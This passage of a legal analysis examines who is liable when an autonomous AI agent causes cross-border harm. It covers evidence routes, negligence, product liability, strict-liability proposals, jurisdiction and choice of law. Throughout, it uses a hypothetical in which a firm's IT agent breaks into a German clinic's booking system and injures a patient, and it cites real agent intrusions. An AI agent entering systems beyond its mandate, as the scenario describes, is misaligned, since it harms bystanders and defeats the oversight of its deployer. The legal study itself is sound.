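These procedures are for criminal cases, so the clinics can't use them for their own lawsuit. In civil and commercial matters, the main treaty is the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970. Under it, a court in one country sends a letter of request to a central authority in another, and a court there gathers the evidence. The Convention calls for speed but sets no deadline. Between Germany and Ireland, an EU regulation on taking evidence serves the same purpose and sets a time limit of 90 days.

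The Hague Convention also lets countries refuse requests for "pre-trial discovery of documents", the wide-ranging exchange of papers that is routine in American lawsuits. A request for every log the Singapore firm holds might therefore be refused. The clinics would do better to ask for one agent's log from one server on one day, but they would first need to know which agent, server and day to name.

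Some national courts can help before that stage. Irish and Singaporean judges can order a company innocently involved in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. In the United States, a federal statute, section 1782, lets someone involved in a foreign case, or seriously planning one, ask the court where a company is based to order the company to hand over documents. The judge may refuse, and the limits on disclosing communications may still apply.

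### The clinic case

The clinics should first copy their logs and disks, before anyone rebuilds the booking system, and report the break-in. The police can then look up the network address to find the Irish host, and order it to preserve its data. A production order for the customer's name, payment details and connection records should reveal the Singapore firm's name within ten days. If the booking system's failure still puts patients in immediate danger, the eight-hour deadline could apply instead.

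The agent's activity log will be harder to get. Even if it is on the Irish server, the police would normally have to send a production order to the company that controls the data, probably the Singapore firm, and would need a special reason to send it to the host instead. If the log is in Singapore, they need mutual legal assistance. German authorities told Europol and Eurojust that they can contact companies directly in places such as the EU and the United States, but must make a formal request elsewhere.

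| Record | What it helps to prove | Who holds it | Route for the police | Route for the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server and firewall logs | When and how the intruder got in | The clinics, Germany | The clinics hand them over | None needed |
| Customer file for the network address | Which account rented the server | The host, Ireland | EU production order | Irish court order |
| Agent's activity log | That this agent disabled the booking system | The firm, in Singapore or on the Irish server | Mutual legal assistance, or possibly an EU order to the host | Singapore court order or Hague request |
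| Account records for the model | Whose key the agent used | The developer, US | Direct request | Section 1782 |
| Prompts and the model's responses | What the firm asked for and how the agent went about it | The developer, US | Mutual legal assistance | Section 1782, ideally with the firm's consent |

The clinics may not have to pursue all of this themselves. German law generally allows a victim's lawyer to inspect the criminal file, so the clinics could build their claim on what the police find. However, a foreign state may attach conditions to the use of evidence it supplies.

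That plan requires a criminal case. Opening one is easy at first, because an unexplained break-in looks like hacking. Once investigators learn from the logs that nobody intended the break-in, they may no longer have grounds to suspect hacking, and so may lose the power to issue further orders. The patient's injury could allow the investigation to continue, because carelessly injuring someone is also a crime in Germany.

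The American records are the most likely to disappear in the meantime. Germany can ask the United States to have them preserved under the Budapest Convention. If the United States agrees, the data must be kept for at least 60 days to give Germany time to send a formal request. But the German police can't ask until they know the US developer is involved, and the developer's name may appear only in the activity log in Singapore. Australia took more than 80 days to learn of the Medicare intrusion. If the German police took that long to identify the developer, a company that deleted its logs after two months would no longer have the records.

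## Is the developer, the deployer or the user liable to the victim?

Even once the clinics know that the Singapore firm ran the agent and the US company built its model, they and the patient need a legal basis for making either company pay. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that victims bear their own losses unless a legal rule shifts those losses to someone else. Negligence and product liability are the main rules that could shift them here. A victim might also try to hold the deployer liable for the agent's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's.

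The liability rules are mostly old and well known, but lawyers lack court decisions that apply them to an agent nobody directed. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that nobody was quite sure of the answer.

### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it and so caused the harm. The harm must also be a kind the law compensates.

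The claim is strongest against a party that made an identifiable mistake, which is often the deployer. The Singapore firm chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how closely to watch it. Herbosch would ask whether the agent suited the job and whether the firm supervised it diligently, and would expect more care from a firm that knew the agent's limits. A developer has a duty to build reliable software and to tell customers how to use it safely. A private user is usually the least at fault. Someone who asks an agent for a place in a fitness class can't inspect the model, and may have had no reason to expect a break-in.

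American lawyers often judge a missing precaution by a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would have prevented (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L), or B < P × L. Suppose that blocking the agent from contacting unknown computers would have cost the Singapore firm 10,000 euros a year and cut the yearly chance of a 2.3 million euro loss by one percentage point. The block would have saved 23,000 euros a year on average, so the firm should have paid for it. If it had cut the chance by a tenth of a point, it would have saved only 2,300 euros a year, and the firm could reasonably have done without it. Nobody can estimate that probability well when an agent chooses its own steps, and the victim has to persuade the court that the firm was negligent.

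Autonomy also raises the problem of foreseeability, because a defendant is liable in negligence only for harm that a careful person could have foreseen. Nobody at the firm expected the agent to enter a German booking system. Herbosch answers that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, and that everyone knows AI systems make errors. But he assumes "weak" AI, which is limited to specific tasks and fails in ways that are easy to list, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. That assumption no longer fits well, because an agent with a browser and a command line is closer to the more general systems that he concedes might cause kinds of harm nobody could predict. Still, after the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, a developer can hardly claim that a break-in is an unforeseeable kind of harm.

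Causation may be harder to prove. The victim has to show that care by the defendant would have prevented the harm, but even a well-trained, well-supervised agent sometimes does damage. If the firm should have reviewed the agent's commands daily but the agent disabled the booking system within minutes, the missed review made no difference. According to Herbosch, American courts ask whether causation is more likely than not, whereas some legal systems require close to 90% certainty. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, and he suggests extending that approach to harm by AI.

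Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence is too narrow a test. His *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that after a road accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a heavy car. He expects courts to ask only whether AI developers applied the established safety techniques. A developer that did so would probably win, even if it knew that those techniques were unreliable and released a powerful model anyway. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

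The Hugging Face intrusion would be an easier case, because a plaintiff could point to the production guardrails that OpenAI left out of the test.

### What AB 316 changes

AB 316, the Californian law that LASST cites in its suit against OpenAI, has been in force since January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from blaming the harm on the AI's autonomy, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, so it covers developers, deployers and users. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is broad enough to include almost any agent.

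The law probably matters most for causation. Without it, a company could argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain between the company's conduct and the damage.

AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable, though. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Victims must still prove that the defendant lacked ordinary care and that this caused them damage. Lawmakers amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

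So the US developer could not tell a Californian court that the agent was to blame. It could still argue that no careful developer would have foreseen what the agent did, or that the Singapore firm gave it reckless permissions. Much of the evidence for blaming the agent would also support the argument about foreseeability, so courts will have to decide how far developers can use an agent's unpredictability as evidence on that question. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

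### Product liability in the United States

The developer is the natural defendant in a product liability claim. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

An American court must accept that an agent is a product before it can apply product liability. Herbosch thinks most courts would, but the argument that the agent is a service gets stronger if the developer runs it and charges for the results. Even then, product liability excludes purely financial loss.

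The victim must also show that the product was defective, and an agent can make a mistake without being defective. A product that departs from its intended design, such as one missing a screw, has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable however careful it was. For a flaw in the design itself, the *Restatement (Third)* of 1998, an influential summary of American law, requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. This test is close to the one for negligence. A design defect is also expensive to prove when even the developer can't fully explain why the model behaved as it did.

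Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A developer can lower those expectations with warnings, which does little to help clinics that never saw them.

Herbosch proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, so that strict liability would apply without a new statute. No established case law supports this yet, and an agent can misbehave for reasons other than bad data. A victim could perhaps argue that an agent that breaks its developer's published rules has departed from its intended design, but this argument would also be new.

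### The European Union's new Directive

The EU has gone further in its revised Product Liability Directive, published as *Liability for defective products* (2024), which applies liability without fault to software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

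Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Earlier models stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software, unless an update or continued learning changes them so substantially that they count as new products. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the Directive against private companies until it becomes national law. Courts would have to interpret the old law as broadly as its wording allows.

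A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The European Union adds in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An agent's unpredictability therefore protects its developer much less here than it does in a negligence case.

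The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the Directive offers a good deal of help:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, if necessary in a form that a non-specialist can understand. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules, for example by lacking a logging function that the law required.
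- If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, whatever the company itself knew. A developer would struggle to use this defence for a break-in after the summer of 2026. It also cannot object that the defect appeared only after release if an update or learning process it controlled caused the defect.

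The rules on damage are much less generous. Only human beings can claim, and they can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they used it exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that they did not use professionally. They cannot claim for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury or damage to property, though national law may allow such a claim on other grounds.

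If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against certain businesses inside it. The drafters had physical goods in mind, and this chain of businesses only partly fits software.

| Who can answer for a foreign manufacturer | When | How well it fits an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Importer, which places a product from outside the EU on the EU market | Whenever there is one | Poorly if the developer sells directly online, since there may be no importer |
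| Authorised representative, which holds a written mandate from the manufacturer for specified tasks | Whenever there is one | Fairly well, because the AI Act requires many foreign developers to appoint a representative |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or dispatches products | Only if the EU has no importer or representative for the product | Hardly at all |
| Distributor, and some online platforms | Only if it fails to identify promptly a responsible business in the EU | Possibly, for app stores and software marketplaces |

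A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, and it would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal hurt businesses such as the clinic chain most, because the Product Liability Directive gives them no claim.

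### Liability for another's acts

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, a victim would have to prove only that the agent did something wrongful while doing its job. This would work best against the deployer, which gives the agent work to do and profits from it.

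An employer's vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and an agent without legal personhood has no duties to breach. American law has traditionally treated a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

Courts can sometimes reach the same result by treating the system's output as the company's own conduct. Herbosch cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot misinformed him about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that chatbot was doing the job the airline had given it, which was to answer customers' questions. The IT agent's job was to look after the Singapore firm's systems, and a court might find that breaking into a stranger's systems was not part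 of that job.

A legislature could instead tell courts to judge the agent's behaviour as if a human had acted that way. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that this fiction will become harder to apply as agents do things that no person can, such as copying themselves or erasing their own memory. Even treating the agent as an employee would not guarantee payment under German law, because an employer can avoid this kind of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. The clinics would again be arguing about whether the firm was careful, though the firm would have to prove that it was.

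### Should developers pay without fault?

The dispute over fault has become more pressing in the United States because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

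Weil would make developers strictly liable. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which can do great damage to others even when people are careful. He argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands as abnormally dangerous too.

Weil's best argument for strict liability, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), is that a dissatisfied customer can switch to another developer, but a third party has no such influence. The German clinics never chose the agent and could not have demanded a safer one. Unless the developer has to pay for their losses, it will spend too little on preventing them. Strict liability also works without agreement on how dangerous AI is, because developers will pay little if agents turn out to be harmless.

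Weil helped to design a narrower version, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides this so well that even a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may be none. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The clinics might fail this test if the Singapore firm should have foreseen the break-in, but they would then have a good negligence claim against the firm.

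Weil acknowledges that strict liability gives a company no financial reason to worry about harm beyond what its assets and insurance can cover. He would therefore add punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where an agent does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. This works better the more common near misses are. If 1,000 occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, the damages can account for a catastrophe up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but only up to ten times if ten occur. Courts would also have to put a figure on a disaster that never happened, and Weil admits that methods for doing so still need work.

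Herbosch also favours strict liability for developers when the victim is a bystander, but with more exceptions. He would not hold a developer liable for harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice. He prefers negligence for deployers, with a standard that rises with their knowledge of the agent and comes close to strict liability for a well-informed expert. He thinks targeted changes to existing law would be enough.

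The two differ more over useful products. Weil answers the worry about innovation by arguing that liability will slow AI only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. Suppose an agent is worth 10 million euros to them and 5 million to the general public, who pay nothing for it, but does 12 million euros of harm to strangers. Society gains 3 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw the agent, because it and its customers would be 2 million worse off. Herbosch takes this problem seriously and proposes spreading part of the cost through compulsory insurance or public money, so that the victim doesn't bear it.

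*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on the AI policy blog Hyperdimensional, credits much of America's recent growth to software and argues that software flourished partly because its makers were so hard to sue. It warns that lawsuits could end that success. They are also unpredictable, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a software developer, and the essay compares the results to a casino in which a few lucky litigants win large sums. Its alternatives include protection from lawsuits for companies that meet industry standards, and contracts in which AI systems negotiate who bears which risk.

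Contracts could work well between a developer and its customers, but a reader commenting on the essay objected that the hard cases involve an injured third party who has no contract with the developer. The essay allows for contracts that compensate bystanders, but the clinics would have no part in negotiating the terms. Weil's objection to industry standards is that safety research has not yet solved the main problems, so a company could follow the best current practice and still release a dangerous model.

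The complaint about unpredictability is fair, but it applies mainly to negligence. Under strict liability a court does not have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, although it still has to decide who caused the harm and how much it cost.

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) describes another option, a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund would suit the clinics, but it would give developers less reason to be careful unless companies with worse records had to pay more into it.

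### The patient's claim

The outcome of the clinic case depends on which country's law applies. Suppose German law applies, Germany has implemented the Directive, and the model and the agent both came into use after 9 December 2026.

The Directive covers the patient, a person with a bodily injury, even though the patient never used the agent. The US company is the manufacturer of the model. The Singapore firm may also be a manufacturer, because it turned the model into an IT agent and EU law counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either.

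Both companies could answer that the agent was never on the European market. The patient would reply that the firm first used it on servers in Ireland, and that the US company sells its model throughout Europe. No court appears to have decided whether running software on a rented European server counts as putting it into service in the EU.

The defect should be easier to prove. An IT agent that breaks into a stranger's computers during ordinary work looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court might presume that it was defective. If the companies blame each other, the patient can ask for their records.

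Causation will be the hardest thing for the patient to prove. The logs may show that the agent disabled the booking system, but the patient must also prove that the failure delayed treatment and that earlier treatment would have prevented the injury. The last point is a medical question on which experts may disagree, and German courts demand a high degree of certainty. The companies will probably also argue that the clinics should have kept a paper backup, but under the Directive, a third party's failings do not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim.

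If the Directive did not apply, the patient could still sue for negligence, because German law makes people liable for carelessly harming someone's health. The Singapore firm would argue that a careful company might expect an IT agent to damage computers but not to injure a patient.

### The clinics' claim

The clinic chain can't use the Directive at all, because it is a company. Its 2.3 million euros depend on negligence.

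German negligence law protects property and certain other rights, but not a business's income as such. If the agent deleted or altered data on the clinics' own servers, a court could treat this as damage to property. The clinics could then recover the 300,000 euros for repairs and the profit they lost, which would be less than the 2 million euros in lost revenue if they saved any costs while they were closed. If the agent only locked staff out, or if the booking system ran on another company's servers, the claim would be weaker, and a court might reject the claim for lost income as pure economic loss. German courts also protect businesses against interference aimed at their operations, but this protection may not apply if the agent got into the booking system by accident.

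The Singapore firm is the better defendant. The clinics could argue that the firm gave an IT agent unrestricted internet access and did not monitor it, and they might be able to prove both with the activity log. A claim against the US company would require them to identify a safeguard that a careful developer would have built in and that would have stopped this break-in. If the agent got in through a weakness that the clinics had neglected to fix, a court could reduce their compensation.

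The patient may also decide that the clinics are the easiest to sue, since they are in Germany and arguably should have had a backup. If the patient wins, the clinics' loss will grow, and they will have to try to recover a share of it from the firm.

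## Which court can hear the claim, and which country's law applies?

Under German law, the patient has a fairly good claim and the clinics have a doubtful one. But a German court may not hear those claims, and if it does, it may not apply German law. Rules on jurisdiction determine which court may hear a case, and choice-of-law rules then determine which country's law that court applies. A judge in San Francisco, for example, can apply German law, usually with help from experts.

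The choice of court matters even if the law is the same, because every court follows its own procedure. An American court would give the clinics much wider access to the developer's documents than a German court would. Each court also follows its own choice-of-law rules, so the same claim can fall under different laws depending on where it is heard. Florey (2026) points out that American limits on jurisdiction also keep courts from applying their own state's law too broadly, though judges rarely acknowledge this.

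### European courts

The main EU rules on jurisdiction are in *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), usually called Brussels Ia. Its basic rule is that claimants sue a defendant in the member state where the defendant is domiciled. A company is domiciled where it has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business. Victims from outside the EU can use this rule too. FIDH's *Under what conditions will an EU Member State court recognize jurisdiction?*, a guide from a human rights federation, gives the example of South Africans who sued the British company Cape plc in England in the late 1990s over its asbestos business in South Africa. A Kenyan victim of a French company's AI agent could sue in France in the same way.

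Under Article 7(2), victims of a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) can also sue in the courts of the place "where the harmful event occurred or may occur". In *Bier v Mines de Potasse d'Alsace* (1976), a Dutch nursery sued a French mining company for damaging its plants by discharging salt into the Rhine upstream. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the place of the "harmful event" covers both where the defendant acted and where the damage occurred, and that the claimant can choose between them. The nursery could therefore sue in the Netherlands.

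A claimant can't rely on one company's conduct in a country to sue another company there if the second company did nothing in that country, according to a summary on Interlex of a CJEU ruling. For example, if a French firm carelessly deployed a German developer's AI agent, the firm's conduct in France would not give a French court jurisdiction over the developer. The victim could still sue the developer in France if the damage occurred there.

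Article 7(2) applies only to defendants domiciled in the EU, which in the clinic case is only the Irish host. For most other defendants, Brussels Ia leaves jurisdiction to each member state's own law. In Germany, Section 32 of the Code of Civil Procedure gives jurisdiction to the court of the place where a tort occurred. German courts read this much as the CJEU read the equivalent EU rule in *Bier*, so an injury in Germany is enough. Section 23 is a fallback if the defendant has assets in Germany, such as a bank account, but the dispute must have a sufficient connection with the country.

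### Where a digital loss occurs

In *Bier* the damaged plants were in Dutch soil, so the damage was clearly in the Netherlands. If an agent deletes files in the cloud or causes a company to lose money, the damage could plausibly be in several places.

*Jurisdiction in tort claims for non-physical harm under Brussels 2012, Article 7(2)* explains that the CJEU counts only the initial damage, not any financial loss the victim later suffers from it in another country. If the clinic chain had a parent company in Luxembourg, the parent could not sue there merely because its profits had fallen. The rule stops claimants from suing wherever they keep their money, but it is hard to apply when the initial damage is purely financial.

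In *VEB v BP* (2021), a Dutch investors' association sued BP in the Netherlands over allegedly misleading statements about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The shareholders had lost money in Dutch investment accounts. The CJEU held that the location of the accounts was not enough to give Dutch courts jurisdiction, because BP had no statutory duty to report to investors in the Netherlands.

The court has been more generous about online publications. The CJEU (2021) let a Czech company sue in France over disparaging comments on the internet, for the part of its loss suffered there, because people in France could read the comments. To recover its whole loss under this rule, a victim with operations in ten countries might have to bring ten lawsuits. It could instead claim everything at once in the defendant's home court.

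In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that Dutch courts could hear a claim over damage in what it called a "virtual space". Two Dutch foundations had sued Apple, arguing that it charged excessive commission on apps and that users suffered as a result, according to the CJEU's *The Netherlands courts have jurisdiction to hear a representative action* (2025). The judges noted that Apple had designed this version of its App Store for the Dutch market, so damage from purchases in that store could occur in the Netherlands wherever the users were at the time, RTÉ reported. Some scholars accused the court of making law, but EAPIL's *A Different Reading of Apple Nederland Store* (2025) treats it as an easy case on international jurisdiction.

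If the clinics' booking system ran on a server in Amsterdam, the ruling could help them argue that a German-language website for patients in Germany is a German virtual space. But Apple, the defendant in that case, had designed its shop for the Dutch market, whereas the Singapore firm had designed nothing for Germany.

### American courts

An American court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. It has general jurisdiction, which covers any claim, over a company that is "at home" in its state, normally because the company is incorporated or has its headquarters there. The US developer is therefore easy to sue in those states.

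Elsewhere the claimant needs specific jurisdiction, which depends on how the defendant, the state and the dispute are connected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the test in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025). The defendant must have deliberately directed its activities at the state or taken advantage of doing business there, the claim must arise out of or relate to those activities, and it must be reasonable to make the defendant face the claim there.

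*Calder v. Jones* (1984) is the leading case on deliberate harm from a distance. A reporter and an editor in Florida produced an allegedly libellous article about an actress in California. The Supreme Court let her sue them in California because they had aimed the article at the state and knew she would suffer most of the harm there.

Courts treat product accidents somewhat differently. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey injured his hand in a metal-cutting machine that an English company had sold through an American distributor. The company had not specifically sought customers in New Jersey, and the Supreme Court found no jurisdiction, though no majority agreed on the reasoning. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Court allowed two suits against Ford in states where the company had not sold the particular cars that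 crashed, because it advertised, sold and serviced the same models there.

A foreign developer that sells subscriptions throughout a state resembles Ford. A developer whose model reached the state only because another company built an agent with it is closer to J. McIntyre. The outcome is less clear if someone has tampered with the product. A brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported Samsung SDI's request that the Supreme Court decide whether a state can claim jurisdiction over a foreign manufacturer whose product had been "jailbroken". Developers of open-weight models have a similar problem, since strangers can remove the models' safeguards.

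Berman (2025) argues that the Supreme Court still has no coherent approach to jurisdiction for the internet era, so lower courts have had to adapt older cases. Brandon Briskin bought sports clothes on his phone in California. The payment form appeared to come from the retailer but came from Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company. Shopify allegedly put tracking software on his phone and used the data to build a profile of him to sell. Shopify argued that it did business everywhere and had not singled out California, where only 8% of its merchants were based. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and overruled its earlier decisions requiring such "differential targeting". It emphasised that Shopify's software had let the company know the phone was in California.

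The US Chamber of Commerce had argued that a broad rule would harm back-end providers whose software has users around the world, according to Claims Journal's *Shopify Must Face Data Privacy Lawsuit in US, Court Rules* (2025). Companies that supply AI models for other companies' agents fit that description well.

Vermont's highest court reached a similar result in the state's suit against Meta over harm to young users. It reasoned that a company that seeks out a state's market for profit can expect lawsuits there, according to Claims Journal's *US Supreme Court Denies Meta’s Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026). Meta had asked the US Supreme Court whether a "forum-agnostic" business model, one that treats every state alike, was enough for jurisdiction (SCOTUSblog, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont*). The Court declined to hear the appeal, which left that question open,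 and courts outside the Ninth Circuit need not follow *Briskin*.

An American court may also decline a case it has the power to hear if a foreign court is available and much better placed, under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. After a plane crash in Scotland, relatives of the Scottish victims sued the American manufacturers in the United States. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court approved the dismissal. It held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less deference, and that less favourable law abroad is not normally a reason to keep the case.

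California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), in which families from Norway and Sweden sued a Californian maker of heart valves. The court upheld an order suspending the cases in California. The company had promised to accept the jurisdiction of the Scandinavian courts and pay any final judgment.

### Can an agent's choice of target count as its deployer's?

The defendants in *Calder* knew where their victim was, and Shopify allegedly did too. An agent that chooses its own target may pick one in a country its deployer never considered. No court appears to have decided whether the agent's choice counts as the deployer's when determining jurisdiction.

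Victims can argue that the agent is the deployer's tool. The Supreme Court accepted in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that entering a state "through an agent, goods, mail, or some other means" is a relevant contact. The Court meant a human agent, and it left open how to treat "virtual" contacts, including the fraudulent use of someone's financial accounts. But the Ninth Circuit relied on the same passage when it treated Shopify's electronic entry into California as a relevant contact.

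An August 2026 ruling gives victims some further support. Perplexity's AI agent shops on Amazon's website for users, and Amazon had sued Perplexity for accessing its computers without permission. The Ninth Circuit called the agent "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It decided that the users were probably the ones accessing Amazon's computers, and lifted an order against Perplexity. The judges limited their ruling to computer-access laws and expressly left tort claims open.

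Perplexity's users had also told the agent to go to Amazon. The law blog internetcases calls this a "volitional nexus", a connection between a person's deliberate conduct and the specific act the machine carries out. The Singapore firm wanted its own systems maintained, so its connection to a break-in in Germany is much weaker. One judge at the hearing in the Amazon case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

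Intent is the main obstacle under *Calder*, which requires an intentional act aimed at the state and knowledge that the harm will occur there. The Singapore firm intentionally chose the agent and set its permissions, but it did not aim either decision at Germany. Calling the agent a tool makes it easier for the victim to prove who acted, but harder to prove that anyone knew where the harm would occur. Suppose the activity log shows that the agent had worked out that the clinics were in Hamburg. If an employee had learned this at work, a court might treat the company as knowing it, but a tool has no knowledge that a court could attribute to its owner.

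*When the Internet Attacks* (Cowie, 2026) proposes a strict test. If a defendant neither sought a market in the state nor left direct evidence of intent to target it, courts should infer targeting only if the defendant deliberately tried to get others to act there, for example to commit violence or fire someone. Few undirected break-ins by AI agents would pass this test, because the agent does the damage itself.

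A court would probably treat a first, unexpected break-in as too accidental to create jurisdiction. It would be less likely to do so if the deployer learned that its agent was entering foreign systems and let it continue. But a rule based on knowledge is awkward, because a firm that closely monitors where its agents go will be easier to sue abroad than one that does not.

Courts in the EU largely avoid this problem because they generally ask where the damage occurred and don't require the defendant to have targeted that place.

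### Which law the court applies

Courts in every EU country except Denmark use the Rome II Regulation of 2007 to choose the law for most torts, even if that law is from a country outside the EU. Under the general rule in Article 4, courts apply the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted. If the victim and the defendant both live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. In either case, a court can apply another country's law if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with that country.

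Article 5 has a special sequence for damage caused by a product. If the two sides live in different countries, the court goes through these countries in order and uses the law of the first one in which the product was on the market:

1. the country where the victim lived when the damage occurred
2. the country where someone acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred.

The defendant can have its own country's law applied if it could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would be on the market in the country whose law would otherwise apply. A manifestly closer connection with another country can again change the result. It is not completely settled whether an AI model that customers use over the internet is a "product" under Article 5, but the EU's decision to cover software in its new Product Liability Directive makes it more likely that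 it is.

Rome II excludes some claims, including those for nuclear damage, for a state's exercise of its public powers, and for violations of privacy or personality rights, such as defamation. If the agent had published the clinics' medical records, a German court would have to apply German choice-of-law rules to a privacy claim. Those rules apply the law of the place where the defendant acted, unless the victim chooses the law of the place where the harm took effect.

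Defamation also led to an early cross-border dispute over AI. In 2023 Brian Hood, a mayor in the Australian state of Victoria, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as guilty in a foreign bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Tran uses the dispute to illustrate how hard it can be to determine jurisdiction and applicable law even when there is only one victim.

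Hood dropped the claim, so no court ruled on either question. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court held that online defamation happens where people download and read the material, so a court in Victoria could probably have heard Hood's case and applied its own law. Proving the claim could have been harder, because he would have needed to show that other people had read the false answer, and ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user.

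Each American state has its own choice-of-law rules, and many no longer automatically apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. California courts first consider whether the laws in question differ on the disputed issue, and then whether each place has a real interest in applying its own. If both do, the court applies the law of the place whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied. The applicable law can differ from one issue to the next. In the clinic case, California has an interest in how carefully its developers work, and Germany has an interest in whether German businesses can recover lost income.

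This method is more flexible than Rome II but less predictable, and courts using it may still apply the law of the place where the harm began. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), a man inhaled asbestos in Oklahoma and became ill after moving to California. California's Supreme Court applied Oklahoma law, under which his claim was too late.

### Terms of service

The Singapore firm and the US company can settle many of these questions between themselves in advance. A developer's terms of service often name a court and a governing law. These terms normally bind a customer who has clearly agreed to them, for example by ticking a box. Courts are more reluctant to enforce terms that a customer had no reason to notice, and EU law restricts clauses that make consumers sue far from home. Between two businesses, a clause naming a court would usually decide where the firm could ask the developer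 to share the cost of compensating the victims.

The clinics never agreed to those terms, so the terms can't limit what they can recover or force them to sue in California. *Agentic AI Part I*, by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, likewise says that contracts can't remove basic tort duties towards third parties.

But the clinics may have another contract with the same developer, for example to use its chatbot to write letters. The developer might argue that the choice-of-court clause in that contract also covers the break-in. The CJEU read such clauses narrowly in *CDC Hydrogen Peroxide* (2015), because customers who accept a general clause do not expect it to cover their supplier's secret cartel. They are also unlikely to expect it to cover a break-in by someone else's agent.

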